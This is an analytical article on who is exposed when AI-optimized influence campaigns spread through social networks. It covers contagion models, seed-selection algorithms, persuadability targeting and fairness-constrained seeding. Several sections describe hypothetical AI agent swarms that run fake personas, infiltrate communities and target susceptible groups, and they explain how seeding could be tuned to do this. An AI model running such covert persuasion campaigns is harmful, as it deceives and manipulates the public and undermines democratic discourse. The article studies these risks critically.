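# Who is exposed when AI-optimized persuasion spreads through social networks

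## Exposure, network position and what AI might change

An influence operation is a coordinated campaign to sway public opinion while hiding who is behind it. On social media, it typically uses accounts that pose as ordinary users, and its messages spread from there through the ties between real people. One person may see these messages hundreds of times while a neighbour never sees them. This difference depends partly on network position, which is where a person sits in the pattern of who knows or follows whom.

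In earlier campaigns, people wrote the posts, ran the accounts and picked the targets. AI can now do much of that work. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots, write fluent text cheaply. AI agents, programs that plan and act with little supervision, can run accounts. In a *Science* policy article, *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2026) argued that coordinated groups of these agents could map social networks, enter vulnerable communities and work from a network's edges instead of its centre. If they are right, AI would change who sees propaganda as well as how much of it there is.

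### Ties, position and the friendship paradox

A social network consists of people (or accounts) and the ties between them. Centrality is any measure of how well placed someone is to spread something. The simplest such measure is degree, the number of ties a person has. Another is betweenness, which counts how often a person lies on the shortest path between two others and so identifies people who connect groups. A community is a set of people with many ties among themselves and few to outsiders. Ties also tend to link people who are alike in politics, age or habits, which sociologists call homophily. As a result, a message that starts among one kind of person mostly reaches others of the same kind.

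On platforms where users follow one another, a user can directly expose their followers to a message and can be exposed by the accounts they follow. Users with more followers also tend to follow more accounts. *Quantifying the Vulnerabilities of the Online Public Square to Adversarial Manipulation Tactics* (Truong, Lou and colleagues, 2019) found a rank correlation of 0.9 between the two counts in a network of about 10,000 Twitter accounts that shared news links. In that network, at least, the accounts best placed to spread a message also tended to be open to messages from the most accounts.

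Inequality in degree, the number of friends each person has, produces the friendship paradox, in which your friends have more friends than you do on average. *Interventions with Inversity in Unknown Networks Can Help Regulate Contagion* (Kumar, Krackhardt and Feld, 2021) gives a four-person example. A, B and C are all friends with one another, and D is friends only with C. Their degrees are 2, 2, 3 and 1, so the average person has 2 friends. A's friends have 2.5 friends on average, as do B's. C's friends average 1.67, and D's only friend has 3. The mean of those four figures is 2.42. If we instead pool everyone's lists of friends, counting each person once for every list they appear on, the average is 18/8, or 2.25. Both averages exceed 2 because C appears on three people's lists and D on only one.

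The pooled version has an exact formula:

average degree of friends = average degree + (variance of degree ÷ average degree)

In the example the variance is 0.5, which gives 2 + 0.5/2 = 2.25. The gap disappears only if everyone has the same number of ties, and it grows when a few people have far more ties than the rest. According to figures collected in Lee and Jo's (2026) review, *Friendship paradoxes in networks*, Facebook users in May 2011 had about 190 friends on average while their friends had about 635, and 92.7% of users had fewer friends than their friends' average.

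That last percentage describes Facebook and does not follow from the formula. Sang Hoon Lee (2025), in *Friendship-paradox paradox*, shows that the inequality between averages does not determine how many people have fewer friends than their friends do. In the school data that the sociologist Scott Feld used to introduce the paradox in 1991, only 80 of 146 girls did.

For the same reason, a message that spreads along social ties disproportionately reaches people with many ties, and tends to reach them early. Lee and Jo describe a study of Twitter in 2009 that compared 50,000 random users with a group of accounts those users followed. The followed accounts posted popular hashtags 7.1 days earlier on average. A campaign that chose its starting accounts at random would therefore still tend to reach well-connected people disproportionately.

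### One contact or several

How far a message spreads also depends on how many of a person's contacts must share it before that person passes it on. In simple contagion, one contact can be enough. *Social Norm Diffusion in Societies* (2026) gives gossip, job advice and contagious disease as examples. In complex contagion, a person needs reinforcement from several others, which is more plausible when taking up the message involves a sacrifice or a risk, as joining a protest does.

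Which ties matter depends on how many adopters a person must hear from before acting. A long tie connects two otherwise distant parts of a network, and a single one is enough to carry gossip across. But suppose everyone in two villages needs to hear from two adopters, and only one tie joins the villages. Even if the whole first village adopts, the second still won't, because nobody there hears from more than one adopter. Centola and Macy (2007) made this argument in *Complex Contagions and the Weakness of Long Ties*. They argued that long ties can impede diffusion as the number of required contacts rises, and that spread depends on the width of the bridge between groups, roughly how many overlapping ties cross it.

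The claim is still disputed. *Long ties accelerate noisy threshold-based contagions* (2018) adds some randomness to the adoption rule, so that people occasionally adopt with fewer contacts than the rule requires, and finds that long ties then speed up complex contagion too. *Direct and Indirect Influence on Likes in Social Media* (2026) reviews controlled experiments that support reinforcement, but notes that some information spreads without it.

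Who is exposed depends on whether a message spreads after one contact or needs several. If one contact is enough, highly connected hubs are the natural carriers, and a campaign can reach many people once each. Dense clusters matter more if several contacts are needed, because the same people have to see the message repeatedly. Ten thousand exposures could then reach 2,500 people four times each, rather than 10,000 people once each.

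AI might loosen this constraint. Reinforcement depends on sources that look independent, and Schroeder and colleagues suggest that one operator could supply many of them by running thousands of AI personas. The operator would then have less need for a real cluster of friends. But the original theory was about peers, and it is unclear whether people would give a set of unfamiliar accounts as much weight as people they know.

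### From a post to a changed mind

The path from a campaign's output to its effect on opinion has five stages. Production means publishing content. Visibility means the content appears where a person could come across it, such as in a feed or search results. Exposure means one person sees one item, whether or not it changes their mind. Adoption means the person takes up the message or passes it on. The last stage is a change of opinion, which may never happen.

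Posts are the easiest thing to count, but their number is a poor guide to the later stages, since ten thousand posts can produce ten million exposures or none. The pro-Kremlin "Pravda" network, which Schroeder and colleagues discuss, duplicates articles across hundreds of web domains that attract few human visitors. Its main audience appears to be the automated crawlers that gather training text for language models. If the tactic works, people will encounter the material in chatbot answers, which counts of website visits will not record. More generally, *Misunderstanding the harms of online misinformation* (Budak, Nyhan and colleagues, 2024) describes the belief that average exposure to problematic content is high as a common misperception.

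Visibility and reshares are both poor measures of exposure, because people skip much of what their feeds contain and most people who see a post do nothing. Truong and colleagues compared reshares with exposures on a simulated platform, counting an exposure whenever a message was in the feed of a user who was active at that moment. Exposures outnumbered reshares by roughly ten to one, but the ratio changed with the size of the cascade, the chain of people who pass a message on. Ten times as many reshares came with about 6.3 times as many exposures for messages from fake accounts (a scaling exponent of 0.8), and about 3.6 times as many for messages from ordinary users (an exponent of 0.56). So even in a model with no missing data, an analyst cannot convert reshares into exposures with a single multiplier. On real platforms, the better measure is the impression, a logged display of an item to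 a user. *Using impression data to improve models of online social influence* criticizes almost all earlier studies for relying on public data instead.

Adoption, such as sharing a post, is an unreliable measure of opinion. People sometimes share posts to mock them, and people who have changed their minds may share nothing. A campaign can also change what people say without changing their views. *Online Influence Campaigns* (2025) notes that flooding a topic, or faking grassroots support for one side, can deter people from contradicting what looks like the majority.

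Two measures describe how exposures fall across a population. Exposure concentration is how unequally exposures are distributed, measured for example by the share that goes to the most exposed 1% of users. The group exposure gap is the difference between two groups in the share of members who saw the campaign at least once. In a hypothetical network with 1,000 users and 10,000 exposures, ten people account for 7,000 of the exposures, another 590 see the campaign about five times each, and 400 never see it. The average of ten exposures per user describes almost nobody. The top 1% of users receive 70% of the exposures, the same proportions that Schroeder and colleagues cite for Russia's 2016 campaign on Twitter.

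Now suppose that 300 people in each age group saw something. The group exposure gap is then zero. But if the ten heaviest recipients are all older, older users receive about 85% of all exposures, so either measure alone would be misleading.

### Wording, person and placement

AI can optimize three separate parts of a persuasion campaign. It can improve the wording by writing many versions of a message and keeping the ones that work. It can improve the choice of person by predicting who is likely to respond. It can also improve placement, meaning where the campaign's accounts sit in the network and whose feeds their posts enter. A campaign that targets a woman because four hundred people see whatever she shares, rather than because she is easily persuaded, is choosing her for placement, and it can succeed even if she doesn't believe the message.

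Homophily, the tendency of similar people to connect, links susceptibility to network position. In *The Susceptibility Paradox in Online Social Influence*, Luceri, Ye and colleagues (2024) measured susceptibility by how often Twitter users shared content after their contacts had exposed them to it. Susceptible users clustered together so strongly that the researchers could predict a user's susceptibility from that of their friends alone. An operator who found one responsive person would therefore probably find others among that person's friends. However, two friends with the same tastes may share the same link because both like it, and the measure would count this as susceptibility even if neither influenced the other.

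The simulation by Truong and colleagues varies the appeal and placement of fake posts independently. Ordinary users reshare posts from 15-message feeds, and fake accounts add worthless content. The outcome is the average quality of what ordinary users see, compared with a platform without fake accounts. Making every fake post maximally appealing cut quality to about 70% of that baseline. Giving fake posts 32 times the exposure of authentic ones cut it slightly further. Getting ordinary users to follow the fake accounts reduced it most, to below half the baseline.

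Placement appears to matter more than wording in these results, but the ranking depends on the settings. In the strongest infiltration case, each user has a 10% chance of following each of some 500 fake accounts. Users therefore follow about 50 fakes on top of roughly 180 real accounts, which is very heavy infiltration. The tests of appeal and flooding assumed only about five fakes per user. "Appeal" in the model means only the likelihood of a reshare, so the result does not measure how well a message persuades.

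Less expectedly, targeting reduced the total harm in the same simulation. Average quality across the network was higher when the fake accounts gained followers mainly among hubs, or among users of one political leaning, than when they gained followers at random. The targeted users were worse off, but their feeds filled up with the campaign's posts, which competed with each other and went stale, and the rest of the network escaped most of them.

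### What Schroeder and colleagues predict

Schroeder and colleagues describe a malicious swarm as a group of AI agents that keep stable identities and memories, pursue shared goals in varied voices, adjust to reactions as they arrive, need little human direction, and can operate on several platforms. They express different degrees of confidence about what such swarms would do. They write that agents "can" use systems that map networks at scale and infiltrate communities with tailored appeals, that agents "could" operate on the periphery, where early mobilization often begins, and that swarms "may" run millions of small experiments to find the best message. They describe the pathways from these capabilities to democratic harm as "conditional claims that may materialize".

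They present a narrower set of developments as already documented, including deepfakes in the 2024 election campaigns of Taiwan, India, Indonesia and the United States, language models that shifted beliefs in laboratory settings, and the Pravda network. In none of these cases did AI agents map a network and choose where to enter it. *AI swarms threaten democracy* (2026), an announcement from BI Norwegian Business School, the institution of one of the lead authors, nonetheless states without qualification that swarms "map out social networks to find vulnerable groups".

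The two network claims are also stronger than the sources cited for them. For infiltration, the article cites the simulation by Truong and colleagues, which assumes that users follow the fake accounts and does not test whether an AI agent could win those followers. For the periphery, it cites *The Critical Periphery in the Growth of Social Protests* (Barberá, Wang and colleagues, 2015), a study of some 30 million tweets about the 2013 Gezi Park protests in Istanbul. The researchers sorted participants into layers by repeatedly removing the least connected. Without the five outermost layers, the protesters' combined audience fell by slightly more than half, mostly because those layers held so many people. They counted followers once for each participant they followed, so the figure is closer to possible exposures than to different people reached. The study is good evidence that peripheral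 users greatly widen a message's audience, but the messages flowed mainly from the core outwards, so it is poor evidence that mobilization starts at the periphery.

It is also unclear whether the prediction implies more or less concentrated exposure. Schroeder and colleagues treat the 2016 campaign, which had a narrow audience, as an example of limits that AI can help overcome. This suggests wider reach and lower concentration. Their account of swarms that seek out vulnerable communities suggests the opposite, with heavier exposure for a few groups and larger gaps between groups. Both could happen at once if a cheap campaign covered everyone lightly and some communities intensively. Measuring total output could not show which of these was happening.

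### Three ways to bear the exposure

The people who "bear" the exposure could be those the campaign reaches most often. They could also be those most easily persuaded, since one exposure may affect an undecided person more than a hundred affect a committed partisan. Or they could be ordinary users who unwittingly pass the message on and lend it their own credibility.

The people who see a message most, the people it influences and the people who spread it may be different. A heavy user who already agrees with the message could see it constantly without being influenced, while a well-connected user could pass it to thousands after seeing it once. Susceptible and well-connected users do overlap somewhat. Luceri and colleagues found that users' friends are on average more susceptible than the users themselves, as one would expect if susceptible people tend to have more ties. The effect is modest.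 In their data on the 2020 US election, as Lee and Jo report, 54.1% of users were less susceptible than their friends' average, compared with 67.2% in a randomized network with the same degrees.

Each meaning also calls for different data. Public reshares reveal many of the carriers. Identifying the people exposed most often requires a platform's records of what it showed to whom. Neither source can identify the people most easily persuaded, because that requires knowing what a person would have believed without the campaign. Researchers need experiments or a credible comparison group to estimate that.

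## Influence maximization: algorithms that choose whom to reach first

Influence maximization is the problem of choosing a fixed number of people to reach directly, called seeds, so that the expected number of people who adopt a message is as large as possible. It comes from marketing, where a company wants to give a few free samples to customers whose friends, and friends' friends, will then buy the product. The standard algorithms determine who is exposed only as a side effect of maximizing adoption. They don't count people who see the message and ignore it, or track which groups those people belong to.

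### Customers who bring other customers

In *Mining the Network Value of Customers* (2001), Domingos and Richardson split a customer's worth into two parts. Her intrinsic value is the expected profit from her own purchases. Her network value is the expected profit from the people she influences, the people they influence, and so on. They estimated both with data from EachMovie, a film recommendation site with 2.8 million ratings. One user influenced another if her ratings shaped the recommendations he saw.

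For one film, they calculated the network value of 9,585 active users and found that a few had very high values. A value of 20 meant that marketing to one person brought free marketing to 20 others. To have a high value, a user needed many contacts, but she also had to like the film and carry weight in the recommendations her contacts received. Those contacts had to be easily influenced and well placed to influence others.

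Network value also depends on who else the company is marketing to. If two customers influence the same friends, paying to reach both is partly a waste. A company therefore can't rank its customers once and market to those at the top.

### Two models of how a message spreads

*Maximizing the Spread of Influence through a Social Network* (Kempe, Kleinberg and Tardos, 2003) introduced the formulation that most later work uses. Given a network, a rule for how adoption spreads and a number *k*, the task is to find the *k* initial adopters, or seeds, that lead to the largest expected number of adopters. The paper focuses on two such rules.

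In the independent cascade model, a form of simple contagion, each person who adopts gets one chance to persuade each contact who hasn't adopted yet. The probability of success is set separately for each tie. New adopters then try their own contacts, and the process stops when a round produces no new adopters.

In the linear threshold model, influence from several contacts adds up. Each of a person's contacts has a weight, and these weights sum to at most 1. Each person also has a random threshold between 0 and 1, and adopts once the combined weight of the contacts who have adopted reaches it. Someone with four contacts weighted 0.25 each needs three of them to adopt if the threshold is 0.6, but only one if it is 0.2.

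Finding the best seeds is NP-hard under both rules, which means nobody knows an efficient method that always finds them. The number of possible seed sets grows too quickly to check them all. Kempe and colleagues therefore looked for a method that provably comes close to the best result.

### Why greedy selection works

Greedy selection starts with no seeds and repeatedly adds the person who would raise expected adoption the most, given the seeds already chosen, until it has *k* seeds. It never reconsiders an earlier choice.

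This works well because seeds have diminishing returns, a property called submodularity. Adding a person to a small set of seeds gains at least as much as adding the same person to a larger set that contains the small one. In the cascade model, the coin for every tie can be flipped in advance, which makes each tie either live or blocked. The adopters are then exactly the people whom a chain of live ties connects to a seed, so each possible seed has a fixed group of people it would win over. A new seed adds only the members of its group whom earlier seeds don't already cover, and having more earlier seeds never increases that number. Since this is true for every outcome of the coin flips, it is also true on average.

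An example with two seeds shows why the guarantee holds. Suppose the best possible pair would produce 100 adopters. At least one of the two must produce 50 or more alone, so the first greedy pick also produces at least 50. That leaves a gap of at most 50. Adding the best pair to the first pick would close the gap, so one of the two must close at least half of it, and the second greedy pick does at least as well. The two greedy picks therefore produce at least 75 adopters.

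With *k* seeds, each pick closes at least 1/*k* of the remaining gap:

share of the best spread ≥ 1 − (1 − 1/*k*)^*k* ≥ 1 − 1/e ≈ 63%

The figure is a minimum that holds even on the worst possible network. In practice the algorithm has to estimate expected adoption, which lowers the guarantee by a small amount, usually written ε. Unless P = NP, no efficient algorithm can guarantee more than the original figure on every network.

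Returns don't always diminish in complex contagion. If everyone needs exactly two adopting contacts, the first seed in a cluster wins over nobody and the second may win over the whole cluster, so returns increase. The linear threshold model avoids this only because its thresholds are random and the calculation averages over them. Kempe and colleagues report that, unless P = NP, no efficient algorithm can guarantee any useful fraction of the best spread in simple models where everyone has the same fixed threshold, such as half of their contacts. So the 63% guarantee doesn't extend to all messages that spread by reinforcement.

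### Sixteen people and two seeds

In this example, sixteen people are split into two groups. Group A has 12 members, including one hub with 6 followers and another with 4. Group B has one hub with 3 followers. No ties connect the groups, and no follower has followers of their own. The campaign has two seeds, who are certain to adopt, and each follower of a hub that adopts has a 0.5 probability of adopting.

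Seeding the first A hub yields 1 + 6 × 0.5 = 4 expected adopters, including the hub itself. Seeding the second yields 3, the B hub 2.5, and any ordinary follower 1. Greedy selection therefore picks both A hubs, for a total of 7 expected adopters, which is 58% of group A and nobody in group B. In this example, the two A hubs are also the best possible pair.

All ten followers in group A see a post from a hub they follow. Including the two seeds, the campaign exposes 12 people, but the algorithm counts only 7 adopters. Everyone in A has seen the message and nobody in B has, so the group exposure gap is as large as it can be. If the adoption probability were 0.1, the algorithm would choose the same two hubs and count 3 adopters, and the campaign would still expose the same 12 people. Adoption understates exposure most when few of the people who see a message are persuaded by it.

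The B hub falls short of being chosen as the second seed by only half an expected adopter, so small changes to the network can change that choice even without a fairness rule. The next section applies such rules to the same sixteen people.

| Change to the example | Gain from second A hub | Gain from B hub | Second seed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 2.5 | A |
| Three of the second A hub's followers also follow the first | 2.25 | 2.5 | B |
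| B's followers adopt with probability 0.7 | 3 | 3.1 | B |
| The B hub follows one of the first A hub's followers | 3 | 1.875 | A |

### What decides who gets the seeds in larger networks

The number of followers matters most when messages spread poorly. If adoption rarely travels beyond one step, a person's value is roughly 1 plus the product of their follower count and the adoption probability, so the algorithm picks the people with the most followers.

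Overlap between hubs has the opposite effect. In the second row of the table, the first hub already gives three of the second hub's followers a 50% chance of adopting. Seeding the second hub would raise that to 75%, adding 0.25 expected adopters for each of them, compared with 0.5 for a follower the first hub doesn't reach. The seed therefore goes to group B. Kempe and colleagues found the same effect in a network of 10,748 physicists linked by joint papers. Under the linear threshold model, greedy selection produced about 18% more adopters than seeding the people with the most ties. Many of the best-connected physicists were clustered together, so seeding all of them was unnecessary.

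The effect was stronger when the message spread easily. With a 10% chance of adoption along each tie, the first well-chosen seed won over almost a quarter of the network, and further hubs added almost nothing because the first had usually reached them already. Beyond 12 seeds, randomly chosen people did better than hubs. With a 1% chance, each seed brought in only about three others. An optimized campaign would therefore choose its later seeds away from the centre of the network if its message spread easily, and would mostly keep choosing hubs if it did not. Field experiments in villages and schools have since compared hubs with randomly chosen people as seeds.

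Greedy selection adds the seed that reaches the most people not already covered by earlier seeds, regardless of their group. This favours large groups, which tend to have more hubs. In the original example, the B hub is chosen third. With three copies of group A, six A hubs would each add 3 or 4 adopters, and the B hub would be chosen seventh. A larger seed budget can therefore close an exposure gap that a small one opens, at least if the smaller group has its own hub.

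Homophily maintains the gap by limiting how much of the message spreads between groups. In the last row of the table, a single tie carries the message from A to B. The B hub now sees it half the time and adopts a quarter of the time, which gives B an expected reach of 1.25 people out of 4. The tie also reduces the gain from seeding B, because some of its members would have adopted anyway, so a small group with a weak link to another group can end up with a little exposure and no seed.

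These results all assume that every adopter counts equally. Kempe and colleagues also allow weights, so that some people's adoption counts for more. If each member of B counted double, the B hub would be worth 5 and be the first choice. An auditor who knows the network but not the operator's weights cannot infer who the seeds were.

### Sampling backwards from the audience

Greedy selection was at first too slow for large platforms. The expected adoption from a set of seeds is intractable to compute exactly, so Kempe and colleagues simulated the spread 10,000 times for each set they considered. Methods with a proven guarantee often took days on networks of a few thousand people.

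The algorithm in *Maximizing Social Influence in Nearly Optimal Time* (Borgs, Brautbar and colleagues, 2012) starts from a randomly chosen person and works backward to find who would have influenced them, instead of calculating whom each possible seed would influence.

1. Pick one person at random from the whole network.
2. Search backwards along the ties that could have brought them the message. Flip a coin for each tie, using its adoption probability, and follow only the ties that succeed.
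3. Record everyone the search finds, including the person picked. This is a reverse-reachable set, and any member of it would have won that person over as a seed.
4. Repeat many times. Then take the person who appears in the most sets, discard those sets, take the person who appears in the most remaining sets, and continue until there are *k* seeds.

The method rests on an exact identity:

expected adopters = number of people × probability that a random set contains a seed

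For the first A hub in the example, the random pick is the hub itself with probability 1/16. The pick is one of the hub's six followers with probability 6/16, and in half of those cases the backward search finds the hub. The hub therefore appears in a set with probability 4/16, and multiplying by 16 gives 4 expected adopters, as before. In 1,600 samples, the first A hub would appear in about 400 sets, the second in 300 and the B hub in 250. Group size affects these counts because three quarters of the people are in group A, so three quarters of the random picks land there.

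The method of Borgs and colleagues saves time by using one batch of samples to evaluate every possible seed. Its running time grows with roughly the sum of the number of people and the number of ties, multiplied by *k* and a logarithm. The running time of earlier methods with guarantees grew with the number of people multiplied by the number of ties.

The number of samples needed depends on how far the best seeds would spread the message, which is unknown at the start. *Influence Maximization in Near-Linear Time* (Tang, Shi and Xiao, 2015) introduced IMM, an algorithm that estimates this spread by testing a series of values. It starts with the assumption that the best seeds would win over half the network and draws enough samples to test this. If the test fails, it tries a quarter, then an eighth, and so on, adding samples each time. The first value to pass gives a lower bound on the best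 spread, which sets the final number of samples.

IMM was up to 100 times faster than its predecessor and handled networks with up to 1.4 billion ties. With ε set to 0.5, it was even faster than the best heuristics that offered no guarantee. At that setting, it guarantees only 1 − 1/e − 0.5, or about 13%, of the best possible spread, though the seeds it found did well in tests.

In *An Issue in the Martingale Analysis of the Influence Maximization Algorithm IMM*, Chen (2018) later found a gap in the proof. The original argument applied to a number of samples fixed in advance, but IMM determines when to stop sampling from the samples it has already drawn. One repair is to discard the samples once their number is determined and draw the same number again, which makes the algorithm slightly slower.

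Backward sampling could also measure exposure. In the cascade model, a person sees the message if they are a seed or if any account they follow adopts it. An auditor could pick random people and check whether a seed would have reached any of the accounts they follow. Exposure also has diminishing returns, so an operator who wanted the message seen rather than believed could maximize it with the same greedy method.

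### What AI adds to seeding

In September 2026, two papers removed the last major inefficiency, the multiplication by *k*, the number of seeds, which hardly matters with 50 seeds but matters a great deal with many thousands. *Maximizing Social Influence in Almost Linear Time* (Seddighin, 2026) chooses seeds in phases and draws fresh samples between phases from the part of the problem that the current seeds don't cover. *Budget-Independent Influence Maximization in Nearly Linear Time* (Zhang, 2026) fills a small share of the seed places at random, favouring people with many incoming ties, and stops any backward search that reaches one of these random picks. With 1,000 seeds and ε at 0.1, about 33 places would be filled this way.

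Zhang developed the algorithm and its proofs in repeated exchanges with GPT-6 Astra ultra, an OpenAI model. Seddighin, whom Zhang credits with the first such result, did the mathematics himself and used AI only to polish the text. Seddighin had circulated a draft in June 2026, three months before the model's release, and considers it unclear whether the model's training included his ideas or the model produced them independently. In either case, a language model helped produce a seeding algorithm at the research frontier.

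The two algorithms choose seeds faster, but their guarantee is the same 63%, less ε. A neural network or language model trained to pick seeds, if it runs efficiently, can't guarantee substantially more for all networks either. It might do better on the kinds of network it trained on, where greedy selection may fall short of the best spread. AI has more room to improve the information that goes into the calculation and the messages that the seeds spread.

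Zaman and Chen (2025), in *Social Media Information Operations*, treat seeding as one of several decisions in an optimized campaign, along with who acts, what they post, how often they post and which users they engage. The network, users' opinions and their activity levels have to come from data. Language models are used mainly to write messages that fit the audience and goal selected by the optimization.

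More persuasive messages can change who is chosen as a seed, depending on whom they persuade. Suppose AI-written messages raised every follower's adoption probability in the sixteen-person example from 0.5 to 0.75. Expected adoption would rise from 7 to 9.5, but the same 12 people would see the message and group B would still see nothing. If the messages were more persuasive only to group B, the algorithm would choose the B hub as the second seed once its followers' adoption probability passed two thirds. An operator who could cheaply tailor messages to a small, neglected group would therefore have more reason to seed it.

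### When some people are more persuadable than others

Most tests of these algorithms give every tie the same probability of passing on influence, typically 1% or 10%. In *Social influence maximization under empirical influence models*, Aral and Dhillon (2018) argued that this misrepresents real networks in important ways. People differ in how much they influence others and in how easily others influence them. These two traits aren't necessarily correlated, and people with similar levels of either may cluster together in the network.

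Aral and Dhillon built eight variants of a model with these features and ran them on six synthetic and six real networks. In each test they treated one variant as the truth, used it to choose seeds, and compared the result with seeds chosen under the usual assumptions. The usual seeds produced 21.7% less adoption on average, and the two seed sets shared only 19.8% of their members. The better seeds were less central and had fewer but more embedded ties, meaning roughly that they and their contacts had more contacts in common.

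The size of the advantage depends on the set-up. Aral and Dhillon based their models on patterns from earlier experiments, but they simulated the spread, and seeds chosen with the correct model should do better. They acknowledge this and stress the size of the difference instead. MIT Sloan went further in a press release, *The power of influencers in social media networks* (2018), which quoted the largest gain, 87%, and said the study "proves" that data can improve how influencers are identified. The low overlap is more informative about exposure, because it means that two operators with the same network and budget but different beliefs about who is persuadable could start from mostly different people.

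In the sixteen-person example, this can make the seeds that produce the most adoption differ from those that produce the most exposure. If the adoption probability is 0.2 for the larger A hub's six followers, 0.5 for the smaller A hub's followers and 0.8 for the B hub's, then seeding these hubs produces an expected 2.2, 3 and 3.4 adopters respectively. The best two seeds are therefore the B hub and the smaller A hub, with 6.4 expected adopters in total. An operator who assumed a probability of 0.5 for everyone would still choose both A hubs and would get only 5.2.

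The better-informed campaign shows the message to 9 people instead of 12, yet wins over more people. Everyone in B now sees it, and no one in the largest hub's audience does. Data on persuadability can thus narrow a campaign's reach and concentrate it on susceptible people. Operators may find many such opportunities in real networks, since Luceri and colleagues found that susceptible Twitter users cluster together.

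### Networks that are only partly known

The algorithms described so far assume that the operator knows the full network. Restocchi, Eshghi and colleagues (2018), in *Influence maximisation in real-world social networks*, call this the most common and most stringent assumption in the field, and note that it usually doesn't hold. Follower lists may be public, but private messages and offline friendships are much harder to observe.

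An accurate list of ties can still overstate how far a message will travel, a problem that early marketing work already ran into. When Domingos and Richardson compared their model's predictions with the films people went on to rate, the correlation was only 0.18, though the only information their model had about each film was its genre. More than half of the users in their network had stopped returning to the site, so recommendations no longer influenced them. Treating everyone as active would have made the estimated gain in profit from a free-film offer 4.7 times larger.

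Their follow-up, Richardson and Domingos (2002), allowed for partial knowledge of the network and for the cost of gathering more, and reported that the approach was robust. That result concerns how well the campaign performs, and different people might still be exposed when the network is only partly known.

Suppose the operator's data miss each tie in the sixteen-person example independently with probability one half, and the operator seeds the two hubs that appear largest. The operator then chooses the B hub about 43% of the time, compared with never when the data are complete. When the B hub displaces the smaller A hub, everyone in group B is exposed instead of no one, but expected adoption falls only from 7 to 6.5, so the operator would hardly notice the mistake.

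Errors that fall mainly on one group have a different effect. If group B communicates through channels the operator can't see, its hub will look smaller than it is, and the algorithm will pass it over every time. For example, a B hub with five followers should get the second seed because it would yield 3.5 expected adopters, but the algorithm would choose the second A hub instead if the data showed only three of the B hub's followers.

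An operator without a map of the network could try to learn from past cascades instead. In the worst case this fails, because an algorithm may need exponentially many examples to guarantee any fixed fraction of the best possible spread. Such cases may be rare in real social networks, and clear community structure could make the task easier.

Schroeder and colleagues predict that AI agents will map networks at scale, which would reduce both kinds of error. The effect on exposure would depend on which ties had been missing. If they were missing at random, small groups would lose the seeds they sometimes receive by accident. If the missing ties had hidden one group, a better map would reveal that group's hubs and could bring its members into the campaign for the first time.

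## Seeding under fairness constraints

Fairness-constrained seeding still aims to win as many adopters as possible, but adds a rule about how they must be distributed across groups. Computer scientists devised these rules mainly for campaigns that help people, such as HIV prevention, job advertisements and landslide preparation, where a group that misses out loses something valuable. The same rules can give the wrong answer for harmful content such as propaganda, because a group is better off without it.

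### Why reach-maximizing campaigns miss people

In *Gaps in Information Access in Social Networks*, Fish, Bashardoust and colleagues (2019) study individuals before groups. They define a person's access as the probability that the message reaches them, and the access gap as the difference in access between two parts of a network.

Their smallest example has four people. The first already has the message and can pass it to the second, who can pass it to the third and fourth. Suppose each attempt succeeds 10% of the time. Average access is then 55% for the first two people and 1% for the last two. A planner with one more seed does best by choosing the second person, which raises average access to 100% for the first two and 10% for the last two. The third and fourth people become ten times as likely to get the message, but the gap between the pairs grows from 54 to 90 percentage points.

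The second person is the best choice under any rule that treats people alike and never counts extra access as a loss, so no such rule can always stop the gap from growing. Fish and colleagues therefore looked for a weaker guarantee, that the group that is behind gains at least something from any campaign that could have helped it. Of the family of averages they examined, only maximizing the lowest access in the network provides this guarantee.

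The tests also covered real networks, including an email network of 1,133 people. When a standard reach-maximizing algorithm chose the seeds, the people most likely to get the message were largely those with many ties or a position near the centre. Seeding whoever was least likely to get the message weakened both patterns. It also appeared to reach more people on average, probably because each new seed was someone the earlier seeds were unlikely to reach. The method took about ten times as long to run.

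Homophily can turn this individual disadvantage into a group disadvantage. In *Seeding Network Influence in Biased Networks and the Benefits of Diversity*, Stoica, Han and Chaintreau (2020) analysed a model network with a majority and a minority. People in the model tend to connect to those who already have many ties, and they accept ties more readily within their own group. As a result, the minority is underrepresented among the best-connected people, and therefore also among the seeds when an algorithm chooses them by number of ties.

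*Inequality in graph algorithms* (Stoica, 2020) compared three ways to choose seeds. Agnostic seeding takes everyone above a single threshold for number of ties. Parity seeding uses a separate threshold for each group, so that the minority's share of the seeds matches its share of the population. Diversity seeding falls between the two. In the paper's simulated network of about 53,000 people with an 18.6% minority, diversity seeding reached more people than agnostic seeding above 9,118 seeds, and parity seeding did so above 11,286. With that many seeds, another majority hub mostly reaches people whom earlier seeds already reach, so a minority hub adds more.

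Seeding can therefore be both fair and far-reaching, but 9,118 seeds is about 17% of that network, far more than most campaigns could contact directly. The gain from diversity seeding may also be small; the survey *FairSNA* (Saxena, Fletcher and Pechenizkiy, 2022) describes it as slight.

### Four rules for sharing adoption

In the rules below, u_c is the share of group c expected to adopt, N_c is the group's size, N is the total population, and k is the number of seeds.

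The maximin rule helps the group with the lowest share as much as possible:

maximize the smallest u_c

Tsang, Wilder and colleagues (2019), in *Group-Fairness in Influence Maximization*, relate this rule to the legal idea of disparate impact, under which a policy can be unfair if one group does much worse than others. In the sixteen-person example, the rule selects the larger A hub and the B hub. Expected adoption falls from 7 people to 6.5, with 33% of group A and 62.5% of group B adopting. Group A is now well behind, but no other pair of seeds would give the lower group more than 33%. Becker, D'Angelo and Ghobadi (2023), in *On the Cost of Demographic Parity in Influence Maximization*, criticize maximin because groups can still receive very different shares.

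Demographic parity requires roughly equal shares:

|u_c − u_d| ≤ δ for every pair of groups c and d

Here δ is the largest difference the planner will tolerate. *Scalable Fair Influence Maximization* (2023) describes strict equality, where δ is zero, as rather hard to achieve. In the example, the only pair of seeds that achieves it is the smaller A hub and one of the B hub's followers. Each group then has 25% adoption, and the total drops to 4 adopters. Both groups would do better under maximin. Philosophers call this problem levelling down, because the rule can make everyone worse off for the sake of equality. Allowing a difference of 10 points helps a little, because the planner can then use the larger A hub and get 5 adopters.

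Diversity constraints, which Tsang and colleagues introduced, ask what each group could do alone:

adopters in group c ≥ the most that c could win alone with k × N_c/N seeds

This entitles a well-connected group to more adopters than a poorly connected group of the same size. Rounding matters a great deal when there are few seeds. In the example, A's fair share is 1.5 seeds and B's is 0.5. Tsang and colleagues round up, so A is entitled to what two seeds could achieve and B to what one could, but two seeds can't satisfy both. Rahmattalabi, Jabbari and colleagues (2020) round down in *Fair Influence Maximization*, so B is entitled to nothing and the original plan, which ignores B, passes the test.

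Rahmattalabi and colleagues proposed a fourth approach, which replaces the strict requirement with a welfare function:

maximize the sum over groups of N_c × u_c^α ÷ α, with α below 1

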